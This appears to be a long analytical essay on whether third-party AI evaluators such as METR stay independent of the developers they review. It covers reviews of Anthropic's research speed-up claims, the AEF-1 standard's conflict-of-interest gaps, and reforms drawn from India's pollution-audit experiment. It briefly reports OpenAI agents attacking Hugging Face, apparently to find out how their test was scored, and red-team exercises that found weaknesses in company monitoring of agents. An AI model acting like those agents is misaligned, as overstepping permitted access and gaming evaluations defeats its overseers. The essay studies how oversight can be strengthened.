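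Suppose Anthropic used to make 1 unit of progress a year and now makes 2. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from AI. AI would then account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and Anthropic would make 1.2 units a year without it. That means AI would be making research about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2), and Anthropic could truthfully say that AI had not doubled the speed of its research.

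But the earlier rate already included some help from AI. If AI had contributed 0.2 of the original unit, Anthropic would be making only 1 unit a year without any AI, and the factor would be exactly two. METR's range for the overall speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3, well to either side of two. METR does not present its reasoning in this form, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. With this much uncertainty, "plausibly crossed" is a fair description, though "probably not crossed" might also have been fair in July, and Anthropic chose the reading under which it had to do less.

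METR was confident that a faster build-up of computing power for training had not caused the speed-up, though it was less certain what had, The Indian Express reports. Rodriguez adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted so long.

The figure of 1.9 depends partly on three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October. Zvi notes that someone using only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. An evaluator without access to unreleased models could have reached that conclusion in good faith, and it would have suited a company that didn't want to appear to be rushing.

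Independent researchers did not always start out more worried than the developer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi, while Anthropic reported at least 1.5 in its system card for Opus 5.5 in September. When METR revised its figure upwards, it moved closer to Anthropic's claims about its technology but further from Anthropic's claims about its threshold. A count of agreements would have to treat these two kinds of claim separately.

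One METR researcher had reached this conclusion earlier from public information. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. That would not necessarily double the speed of progress, because researchers may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Kwa discloses in his note that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions, and that Anthropic's model Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had.

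In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, covering the speed of its progress and where it stands against its safety policy. If Anthropic declares the threshold crossed, METR's disagreement will have changed Anthropic's account. If Anthropic concludes that the threshold is further off than METR thinks, readers will have two published answers to the same question, and METR's next review will show whether METR keeps to its answer.

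### Four companies in one report

In the Anthropic reviews, the developer wrote the claims and METR responded. METR reversed this in its Frontier Risk Report of 19 May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Six months earlier, METR (2025) had said it planned to assess each company as a whole rather than one model at a time, ask each for information, and combine the results into a public report on the industry.

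According to METR, the pilot examined the AI agents that the companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March, and the risk that those agents would escape control. Because four companies answered to a framework that METR had chosen, no single company could easily impose its own view of what mattered. If one company calls an incident a "misconfiguration" and another calls a similar incident "misaligned behaviour", an evaluator who sees both will notice that the descriptions differ more than the incidents do.

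The public report merges the findings from METR's four private reports, so readers can learn almost nothing from it about whether METR has become milder towards Anthropic.

The pilot also added to an already close relationship between METR and Anthropic. During the pilot's assessment period, METR was finishing its sabotage review for Anthropic and starting the one on automated research. On 26 March it published the results of a three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring systems. METR reused some private information from one review in the next, which presumably saved time. But if Anthropic had misinformed METR in February, METR could have repeated the error in several pieces of work.

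### OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack

METR's list of publications contains no comparable series of reviews for OpenAI. Its work with OpenAI has mostly been testing models before release. The closest equivalent is from October 2025, when METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's risk experiments for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and what OpenAI did in response. Because the subjects keep changing, readers can't follow one disagreement through several reports as they can with Anthropic.

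OpenAI and outside investigators both published accounts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which allows a different comparison. As with the word "misconfiguration", blaming the test environment suggests improving the set-up, while blaming the agents' behaviour suggests changing their training.

METR and Redwood concentrated on the agents. The title of the 26 August report, as listed by METR, describes an investigation of their "behavior, reasoning and collaboration". METR concluded that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to find out how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's own technical report described how the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. Both accounts can be accurate, but OpenAI's also presents the company as having found a problem and dealt with it.

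METR and Redwood revised the emphasis and tone of their report after OpenAI commented on it, so readers can't tell from the published text how they would have weighed the causes on their own. But on 28 July, a month before the report came out, METR had published a list of questions that outsiders should answer about agents that act against people's intentions, and the access they might need to do so. The August report kept to the agents' behaviour, so OpenAI's comments don't seem to have changed METR's framing, at least in the choice of subject.

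On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony that discussed the attack alongside patterns across the industry. OpenAI might welcome that framing because it spreads the blame, or dislike it because an industry-wide pattern is harder to dismiss as an isolated incident. Whether a framing helps or hurts a developer depends on which explanation the audience would otherwise have believed.

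METR and OpenAI kept working together after the criticism. On 22 October METR published the results of another three-week exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood tested how well OpenAI monitors its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as METR's tester had at Anthropic in March. METR has now reported the same kind of weakness at both companies, which is some evidence that it isn't more lenient with one of them.

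### Reading the reviews as a series

METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk each time in the table below, which looks at first like an evaluator that always sides with its subject. The last column gives a different impression. (The table omits the lightweight review of 20 October, which rested on Anthropic's report alone.)

| Review | METR on the level of risk | METR on Anthropic's case |
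|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Low | The evidence is strong enough overall to support the conclusion |
| March 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims are weak without more analysis |
| May 2026 | Very low | The evidence is inadequate |
| November 2026 | Low | The public report understates the acceleration, and the models may have crossed a threshold |

METR became more critical of Anthropic's case with each of these reviews, the opposite of what framing drift would produce. Its labels also became harsher. In October 2025, METR graded a claim "Non-critical" if it had a significant but not decisive problem. By March, the grade with much the same definition was "Significant issue(s)".

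This is still weak evidence of independence, because the first two reviews were about sabotage and the other two were about automated research, where Anthropic's evidence may have been worse. The models also became more capable, so a claim that they posed little risk needed a better argument each time. An evaluator could have lowered its standards and still become more critical if the quality of Anthropic's arguments had fallen faster.

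The repeated agreement about risk is equally weak evidence of capture. If an independent evaluator would have agreed with a given claim 95% of the time and a captured one always, each agreement raises the odds of capture by a factor of 1.05. Four of them raise the odds by about 1.2, even if each counts separately. (The 95% is a guess, but few people outside METR have argued that Opus 4 was about to cause a catastrophe.)

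METR's disagreement in November is more informative, because a captured evaluator had an easy way to avoid it. It could have written that risk was low and stopped there. Yet the finding was not purely unwelcome, since investors in the coming share sale might have liked it. A better test would be a finding that hurt Anthropic commercially and flattered it in no way, such as a safeguard that had failed for months without anybody noticing. (Anthropic itself disclosed something of the kind in August, an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests.)

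The wording of a verdict can also vary within a single review, which makes verdicts harder to score. METR called the risk of sabotage "low" in the summary of its October 2025 review, but agreed in the body that the risk was "very low". If coders gave those words different scores, the difference within that one review would be as large as the change in Anthropic's own rating of misalignment risk between February and August.

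All of these reviews come from METR, so any bias it had from the start would affect every row of the table. Anthropic published an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger alongside METR's in 2025. They could catch some of METR's mistakes, but as Anthropic employees they could not correct for any sympathy for the company that they shared with METR.

METR's private drafts would be more informative than another public review. Even the "original" May review dates from 27 April, a month after METR sent Anthropic a first list of disagreements and two weeks after it sent a full draft. The 25 March list is the closest record of METR's opinion before the negotiation began. The equivalent for the sabotage report is the 25 February draft, and for the 2025 pilot it is the version with 23 disagreements, at most 12 of which have been made public.

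## Rules on who may evaluate, who chooses them and who pays

Anthropic agreed to let METR write those reviews, and a handful of METR's staff made the judgments in them. Readers who can't see the drafts may want to know whether any of those people own Anthropic shares, used to work there or hope to. Evaluators have written rules about such ties. Economists have also tested what happens in India when someone other than the factory being audited chooses and pays the auditor.

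### What AEF-1 forbids and what evaluators must disclose

The AI Evaluator Forum published the AEF-1 standard in 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* lists METR, Transluce, SecureBio and RAND among the forum's eight founding members. The organisations that wrote the standard therefore also have to follow it, although the European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions.

Evaluators apply AEF-1 to one evaluation at a time, using a checklist. Much of AEF-1 sets conditions for the work itself, which Adan and colleagues summarise as enough access, computing power and time for thorough testing, and the freedom to decide the scope, methods and presentation of results.

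AEF-1's one firm prohibition on ties to developers is that the developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Evaluators must disclose most other ties as potential conflicts of interest. For example, the checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Because this question is in the disclosure section, an evaluator who answers yes must tell readers but can apparently continue the evaluation.

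SecureBio helped to develop AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies the standard. SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on its results, but it asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and discloses in its public reports whether they did. An evaluator can thus comply with AEF-1 while taking a developer's money, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings.

SecureBio also keeps control of the analysis and write-up of its public reports, and gives developers no authority to redact unfavourable findings. This seems to conflict with Reuters' report that Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes about the August risk report. SecureBio promises to follow its principles in every "model assessment", but it may not count reviewing a developer's document as a model assessment. If so, the evaluators who depend most on a developer's account could be working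 outside the standard.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, calls for stricter rules for embedded evaluators. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic breaks the letter's rule against other significant business, but it doesn't obviously break AEF-1, because a business partner need not control the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) is the strictest of the three texts.

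| Tie | AEF-1 | September letter | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control by the developer | Forbidden | Forbidden, as is ownership | Auditors must be free from commercial influence |
| Fee from the developer | Disclose | Allowed if it doesn't depend on findings | Limits on material revenue; other ways of paying "urgently explored" |
| Shares in the developer | Disclose | Disclose and mitigate | Lead auditors may not hold them directly |
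| Past or future job at the developer | No specific question | Disclose and mitigate | Cooling-off periods in both directions |

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce among its many authors, though being listed doesn't mean endorsing every rule. So people at the leading evaluators had helped write a paper with stricter rules than AEF-1 months before Bak-Coleman called AEF-1 too weak.

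### Five criticisms of AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved with the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. On 3 December he responded with a list of five loopholes in it. Neither the Forum nor METR appears to have published a reply. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) illustrates several of the loopholes with a story about rag dolls. Andy co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from his father, who had also invested in the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. No specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

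**Past and future jobs.** AEF-1's question about employment covers only people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman gives three examples of what it misses:

- One of the people behind METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while METR's checklist said "No" to simultaneous employment.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report. The checklist for that report doesn't mention his former job.
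- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its system card for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model.

The job talks are the most serious of these, because the evaluator still had something to gain. But Bak-Coleman's source for them is the section of METR's own assessment that contains its disclosures. METR's "No" was accurate, and it apparently told readers about the talks anyway, so the problem is the checklist's narrow question rather than concealment by METR. There is also no sign that the talks made the assessment milder, since its estimate of the speed-up was higher than Anthropic's. A reader would still want to know which parts of the assessment that evaluator worked on.

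Cunningham's case is a clearer failure of disclosure. METR's report covered OpenAI and three other companies, and he seems to have left OpenAI by September 2025, about five months before the assessment began. The journal PNAS asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months. A similar rule in AEF-1 would have covered him and probably Hewitt, and a question about job discussions would cover the remaining case. Both changes would add a few minutes of paperwork for evaluators.

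AEF-1 forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it does not forbid control by the developer's competitors. Goodfire became an embedded evaluator at OpenAI in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so this is an example of a financial tie to a competitor but not yet of control by one.

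Such a tie could make a report on OpenAI too harsh, because Anthropic would gain from criticism of its competitor, whereas capture by OpenAI could make the report too lenient. Bak-Coleman suggests a model from American heart medicine, where an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion of a guideline but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Goodfire could likewise explain what it found inside OpenAI's models and leave the verdict to somebody else.

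**Family, friends and colleagues.** AEF-1 addresses shares held directly by an evaluator's spouse or dependants, but in the story the shares belong to a sister. Extending the rule to siblings would be easy. Writing a rule for friends and former colleagues is harder, because the field is so small that nearly everyone has some at the developers. If evaluators had to declare every friendship, their reports would contain long lists of little use to readers. A narrower rule could cover evaluators who have managed someone whose work they are evaluating, or shared a home or business with them.

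**Future access.** An evaluator that fears losing its next invitation has a conflict of interest, but AEF-1 doesn't cover it because the standard applies to a single evaluation. Adan and colleagues point out that the standard also assumes the evaluator already has access. Disclosure could help a little, though it wouldn't remove the fear. An evaluator could state when its agreement ends, who decides whether to renew it, and whether it is negotiating for more access. METR and Redwood went some way towards this when they admitted that the risk of deterring developers had affected their report on the Hugging Face attack.

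**Donors' holdings.** Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. She also reports that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies going public.

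The effect of a single report on this money is probably small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor plans to give away $1 billion of a developer's shares over ten years, with 1% of its grants going to one evaluator. A report that lowered the share price by 2% would cost the donor $20 million and the evaluator $200,000, or $20,000 a year. An evaluator with a budget of several million dollars would hardly notice. But displeasing the donor could cost it the whole grant, and a reader can't assess that risk without knowing what the donor owns. Evaluators could ask their largest donors for that information, though they would lose some who prefer privacy.

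Bak-Coleman describes the evaluations behind AEF-1 as "clearly captured", but his examples show only that the ties exist. Better disclosure or somewhat broader definitions would address three of his five criticisms. The other two, about future access and donors, concern what an evaluator stands to lose, and changing that requires changing who chooses and pays the evaluator.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

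In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system and left the other 240 under the existing one.

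The new system changed several things:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. The auditors got a fixed fee from a common pool, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent technicians repeated about a fifth of the readings, chosen at random, soon after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

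Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when 59% did. So out of every 100 factories, auditors declared 93 compliant, and at least 52 of those, more than half, were over the limit.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Many of the same audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from picking more honest firms. The auditors already knew how to measure pollution accurately, and their incentives determined whether they reported what they found.

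The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The biggest cuts came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes made auditors more honest. An auditor may have become honest because the factory could no longer dismiss her, because the fee paid for real measurements, or because a technician might repeat her measurements and find false ones. The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, so the two years can be compared, but by the second year the auditors also had a year's experience of having their measurements repeated. To separate the effects of all four changes, the researchers would have needed a group for every combination, or 16 groups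 of about 30 factories each. Groups that small could probably reveal only very large effects.

Most proposals for AI evaluation adopt only some of the Gujarat reform's changes. A common fund without repeat measurements might have most of that reform's effect or almost none of it.

AI evaluations also differ from the factory audits in Gujarat. A technician can return to a chimney and take a second reading to check whether the auditor told the truth. Someone else can likewise check an evaluator's count of successful cyberattacks by running the same model on the same tasks. But nobody can check the judgment that "the risk is low" by repeating a measurement. The Gujarat regulator could also punish factories, so accurate reports had consequences. The law required factories to have an audit, while Anthropic and OpenAI can still decide whether to have one. The auditors in Gujarat needed a few visits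 and standard equipment, but METR needed months of access to confidential data.

This is still the best available evidence on the question, and it supports reform most strongly for tests that a second team can repeat.

### A common fund for AI evaluators

With a common fund, developers would no longer control their evaluators' pay. Under a proposal published in Tech Policy Press in July 2025, each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend $19–100 billion a year, that comes to roughly $10–50 million each, which the article compares with the audit fees of large American companies. The fund would also choose the evaluators.

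Developers might still influence such a fund. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding, though an independent nonprofit would run the fund. Contributions would also be voluntary, so a company that disliked several reports in a row could stop paying.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends making payment compulsory and keeping both developers and evaluators off the fund's governing body. The paper points to several precedents. American public companies must pay a fee to support the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's reviews. (The first of these is an imperfect precedent, because the fee pays for the overseer while companies continue to choose and pay their own auditors.)

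The fund would set aside a reserve to repeat evaluations when there was reason to, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that work. This comes closest to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, except that the technicians there chose at random which readings to repeat. Repeats deter an evaluator less if it can predict what will trigger them.

The paper also rejects paying evaluators more for finding more failures, because such a bonus would encourage them to exaggerate. The Gujarat bonus avoided this problem by rewarding readings that matched a repeat measurement, whether they were high or low. An AI fund could do the same for tests with clear answers, but on matters of judgment, rewarding agreement would encourage evaluators to guess what the second team would say.

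The main drawback of a common fund is that every evaluator would depend on the same source of money. METR now has several donors and could survive losing one. If a fund replaced them, its managers could shape the whole field by favoring work on certain risks or methods, and evaluators might soften their reports to please those managers. An evaluator could reduce this danger by keeping some donors of its own. A fund would also not remove the pressure on evaluators who need access to a developer's unreleased models or want a job there.

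### Choosing evaluators by lot

Whoever chooses the evaluator can influence the result without pressuring anybody. Suppose three honest evaluators would each have a 50% chance of judging a borderline model safe, independently of each other. A developer that consulted them in turn and published the first favourable report would get one 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Banks did something similar before the 2008 financial crisis, when they paid rating agencies to assess their securities. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency would go to another.

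Random assignment prevents this and also removes the threat of not being invited back. In the earlier invented example, a harsh report raised an evaluator's risk of losing access by 20 percentage points, so the evaluator needed to be 70% sure before writing one. If a lottery decided who got the next evaluation regardless of past reports, that extra risk would vanish and the threshold would drop to 50%. But this works only if the developer can't refuse the winner or leave the scheme, since either would let it shut out an evaluator over a harsh report.

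The shortage of evaluators limits what a lottery can do. For example, there might be 30 organisations that can evaluate AI models, of which 6 know enough biology, and only 3 of those have good enough security to handle an unreleased model. If one of the 3 sells a product built on the developer's model and another has just hired the head of the developer's biology team, only one candidate is left, and the developer can work out who it will be. A lottery among unqualified organisations would be worse than no lottery, because they might miss a real danger.

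*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a less random way to choose evaluators. They would bid for each job by submitting a plan, and a committee would check their expertise and security before comparing prices. If several qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them or choose by competition. The company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but couldn't choose one itself. This would help match evaluators to difficult jobs. It would also give the committee discretion that a lottery does not, so its members would need rules about their own ties to developers.

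An evaluator that moves between competitors learns the secrets of each. A developer may reasonably give it less access than it would give a long-term partner, and the reduced access may harm the evaluation more than the lottery improves it. Separate teams with no access to each other's files would help, but a field of a few dozen organisations, many of them small, can't form many such teams.

### Fixed funding, rotation and cooling-off periods

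Funding guaranteed for several years protects an evaluator's budget if it angers a developer, but only until the money runs out. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, because the funder can't withdraw it at will, but they treat a provider's free computing credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that standard, METR's donations are secure while the grants last, but its free tokens from developers are not.

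Fixed funding postpones an overseer's dependence on the company it oversees until the next payment is due, unless somebody else makes that payment. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against the company's content decisions, is an example. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover the Board's first six years. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must consent before anybody ends one early. But Meta also tops up the trust from time to time, and the Board can't continue without Meta's money.

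Long commitments also make it harder to drop a poor evaluator. The milestone payments proposed in *Key Institutional Considerations* would limit this risk. The paper also proposes reserving part of the fund for training and new entrants. This may do more for independence in the long run, because every other measure here works better with more evaluators to choose from.

Rotation limits how much future access an evaluator has to lose. In the earlier example, each further year of access was worth 2 units, discounted by 20% a year. If the evaluator has one three-year term and can't renew it, it has 2 + 1.6 = 3.6 units at stake when it writes its first report, instead of 10. A harsh report then loses it 0.2 × 3.6 = 0.72 units, so it needs to be 57% sure to write one, instead of 70%. The threshold drops to 54% for the second report and 50% for the last. The evaluator would therefore become freer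 to criticise each year, whereas a growing relationship can cause drift in the opposite direction.

Rotation loses knowledge, and research on financial auditors suggests that this does the most harm in a new auditor's first few years. With three-year terms, a developer could always be evaluated by newcomers. If there were only three qualified evaluators, each would return after six years away, so it would still have some reason to stay on good terms with the developer. It may be better to keep the organisation and replace the person who leads the evaluation.

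Cooling-off periods address jobs rather than contracts. When staff come from a developer, a narrow rule excludes few of them from each evaluation. Suppose an evaluator has 40 staff, and 12 of them left one of four developers within the past two years, three from each. If the rule bars those 12 from evaluating any developer, the evaluator can't use 30% of its staff for evaluations. If it bars them only from evaluating their former employer, 37 of the 40 can work on each developer. The other three know its systems best, but they could explain those systems to the team and leave the judgments to others.

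Shares are a similar problem. According to the Tech Policy Press article, some experts will come from AI companies and usually can't sell their equity for a certain period. A complete ban on owning shares would exclude them until they can sell, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* applies its ban on direct holdings to lead auditors.

People who leave an evaluator for a developer are harder to deal with. Suppose a researcher earns $250,000 and a developer would pay her $1 million, the same ratio as in Bak-Coleman's story. If a harsh report reduced her chance of an offer from 20% to 10%, it would cost her $75,000 in expected pay for the first year alone. A compulsory one-year wait might halve both chances, because the developer would often hire somebody else meanwhile, but the report would still cost her $37,500.

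Evaluators already struggle to match developers' salaries, and a rule that closed off the best-paid jobs for a year would deter some recruits from joining. An evaluator could pay departing staff to wait, at $250,000 each in this example. It would be cheaper to require anyone who starts discussing a job with a developer to disclose it and immediately stop working on that developer's evaluation. That rule would have applied to METR's evaluator in November. But the rule depends on people being honest about their job talks, and it would take an expert off a project at short notice, perhaps when nobody else on the team could do the work.

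## Second opinions, oversight of evaluators and legal requirements

Rules about fees, jobs and shares can reduce the pressure on evaluators, but some evaluators will probably drift anyway. Other safeguards give someone else a chance to notice the drift, such as having a second team judge the same evidence or a public body inspect evaluators' files. Few of these safeguards are in use in AI so far.

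### What the Forum's letter asks for

In its letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum called on every frontier developer to embed several evaluators with different expertise. It also asked developers to encourage these evaluators to say where they disagree with each other and with the company's own staff.

The letter asks that evaluators have prompt, unfiltered access to a developer's board. METR's team cannot order Anthropic to delay a release, but the board could. Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitor has been failing for months, and the manager responsible calls it a minor fault. Unless the evaluator can speak to the directors directly, they may hear only the manager's version. Directors also answer to investors, though, so this access is a better check on managers than on the company as a whole.

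Another condition is that developers must not retaliate against evaluators for choosing reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. The letter mentions protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would continue after a harsh report. It is harder to prevent a developer from retaliating by not renewing an agreement, because the developer can always give another reason.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have several evaluators, but they mostly work on different questions. METR reviewed the sections of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment and automated research, while SecureBio reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. If SecureBio became too lenient, METR would be unlikely to notice. The letter asks for multiple organisations "across a range of priority risk areas", which a developer could satisfy with one evaluator for each area, leaving readers with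 only one opinion on each risk.

### Two teams with the same evidence

A real second opinion requires two teams to answer the same question separately. It could work like this:

1. An oversight body writes the question and gives both teams the same file of evidence.
2. Each team writes down its conclusion, its confidence and the evidence that mattered most, without contacting the other.
3. Both teams submit their answers before either sees the other's.
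4. They meet to find out why they differ, and may revise their answers.
5. The public report gives the original answers as well as the revised ones.

Suppose one team puts the chance that a model has crossed a danger threshold at 20%, another puts it at 60%, and after talking they settle on 40%. A report with only the final figure would hide how uncertain the evidence is and how far each team moved. If the same team gave the lower estimate every year and the gap kept growing, that would be a reason to examine both teams' work.

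No developer appears to have arranged an independent second opinion. In the closest case, from October 2025, Anthropic published an internal review of its sabotage report alongside METR's review. But the internal reviewers were Anthropic employees, and METR had their review while writing its own. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack together and published one account, so readers can't tell what each would have concluded alone.

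### Why several evaluators can make the same mistake

Suppose each team misses 20% of serious problems. If their misses are independent, two teams will both miss only 4%. But suppose half of each team's misses have a common cause, for example because the developer never handed over the relevant records. Then every team misses the same 10% of problems, and each independently misses one in nine of the rest. Two teams will both miss about 11%. Five teams will still all miss just over 10%, because adding teams doesn't give any of them the missing records.

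Two evaluators would also agree with each other and both be wrong if they accepted the same mistaken assurance, like the one Anthropic gave METR in 2025 and later corrected. They can lower this risk by requesting evidence separately and interviewing different employees.

Shared training and social circles could also lead people to make the same errors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* quotes researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, and warn of an ideological "monoculture". If both groups think the main danger is a scheming model, neither may look closely at more mundane failures. Common donors could reinforce this shared focus by funding people who share their priorities. There is good evidence that evaluators have the same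 funders, but nobody has shown that this makes them miss the same problems.

Governments' AI safety institutes have run joint tests in which many organisations took part but few ran the models. Adan and colleagues classified the roles of all ten member institutes in the three joint exercises that their international network has published, and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute, for instance, built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili for a 2025 exercise on AI agents, but there is no record that it ran any models. Adan and colleagues were studying who holds power over evaluations, but this division of roles could also let errors through. If the leading institutes' scoring software overlooked a type of failure, a report with ten institutes' names on it could contain a mistake that nobody else had been in a position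 to catch.

The best choice for a second team may be a somewhat less experienced one whose donors, methods and former employers differ from the first team's. It may make more errors, but its errors are less likely to be the same as the first team's.

### Reviewers with no contact with the developer

*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes panels of reviewers who have never met the developer's staff and had no part in the original evaluation. They would therefore have no friendships with the staff to protect and no earlier verdict to defend. A common fund would pay the reviewers, and its administrator would choose them. The proposal is based on the British financial regulator's power to order an independent expert review of a firm, although in that system the firm pays for the review and may appoint the reviewer.

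The panels would mainly hear contested findings, so they would be better at catching findings that are too harsh than ones that are too lenient. A developer will contest unfair criticism. But when an evaluator is too lenient, neither the evaluator nor the developer has a reason to complain, and outsiders usually can't see enough to object. To catch drift towards the developer, the panels would also need to review favourable findings, preferably chosen at random.

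An outside panel may misread the evidence without the original evaluator's explanation, so it could score the evidence once before hearing that explanation and again afterward. Recording both scores would show how much the explanation changed the panel's judgment.

A related idea from forensic science is to test the examiners. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests proficiency tests that would, where feasible, be mixed into routine work so that evaluators did not know which cases were real. Suppose an oversight body plants 10 faulty safety records among an evaluator's files each year, and the evaluator reports 9 of them in its first year and 5 in its third. If the evaluator's behavior had not changed, a drop at least that large would happen about 7% of the time, so the result would be suggestive but not conclusive. The test would measure leniency as well as skill, because an evaluator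 that noticed a fault but did not report it would get no credit. The test would be difficult to run inside a developer, where an embedded evaluator could ask an engineer about an odd record and learn that it was fake.

### Dissents and predictions

Evaluators can also report disagreements within a single team. METR already does this to some extent. In its November assessment of Anthropic, it presented its main estimate as the view of most of the staff involved, and Kwa disclosed in his July note that colleagues disputed his assumptions.

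"Most of the staff" could mean four people out of six or all but one. A fuller dissent would state how many people disagreed, what they would have concluded and on what evidence. Over several reports, readers could see whether the dissenters had been persuaded, had left or had stopped objecting. Evaluators would need the option of dissenting anonymously, because a developer might otherwise decline to hire someone who had wanted harsher wording.

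Recording predictions in advance can help keep an evaluator's standards from slowly slipping. For example, before seeing any results, an evaluator could write that the developer's safety claim would be refuted if a monitor missed more than 5% of attacks. If the monitor then misses 7%, the evaluator may still have good reasons to call the system safe, but it must explain why its earlier standard was wrong.

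Predictions can also reveal a bias the evaluator is unaware of. Suppose an evaluator forecasts each year how many of 100 simulated attacks a monitor will miss, and a separate team then runs the attacks. In the first year the evaluator expects 10 misses and the team finds 11. In the third year it expects 4 and the team finds 10. If the monitor's true miss rate were 4%, the chance of 10 or more misses would be less than 1%, so the evaluator has come to trust the monitor too much. This method works only when there is a result to compare with the forecast, and a bad forecast may also come from ignorance rather than bias.

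*Key Institutional Considerations* calls for evaluators to record a plan before testing begins, including the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. Evaluators would have to justify later changes and separate planned tests from exploratory ones in their reports. This would make it harder to quietly drop a test that had gone badly, but the plan need not include the result the evaluator expects.

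### Inspecting the evaluators

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, inspects American accounting firms that audit public companies by reviewing parts of their audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

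*Key Institutional Considerations* describes such a body in more detail. The body would examine some evaluations at random, along with high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. For each, it would accept the work, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, the body would pause the evaluator's new assignments and might end its right to do the work.

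Even infrequent random inspections could make a difference. If the body inspected 10% of evaluations, an evaluator that did four a year would have a 34% chance of being inspected at least once in a year (1 − 0.9⁴) and an 88% chance over five years. Inspectors would see working notes as well as the finished report, so they could check whether a conclusion had softened between drafts and whether new evidence justified the change.

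The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's experience suggests that inspectors can be captured too. AI evaluation is a field of only a few dozen organisations, so the people who understand it well enough to inspect it may have worked for the evaluators they would inspect.

### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed expert body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. The November 2026 paper is the most detailed attempt so far to work out what else a system of IVOs would need. It proposes that IVOs produce evidence while regulators and courts decide what follows from it, and that nobody both writes the rules and applies them. Separate institutions would license IVOs, certify individual evaluators, test the methods they use, pay them and settle disputes.

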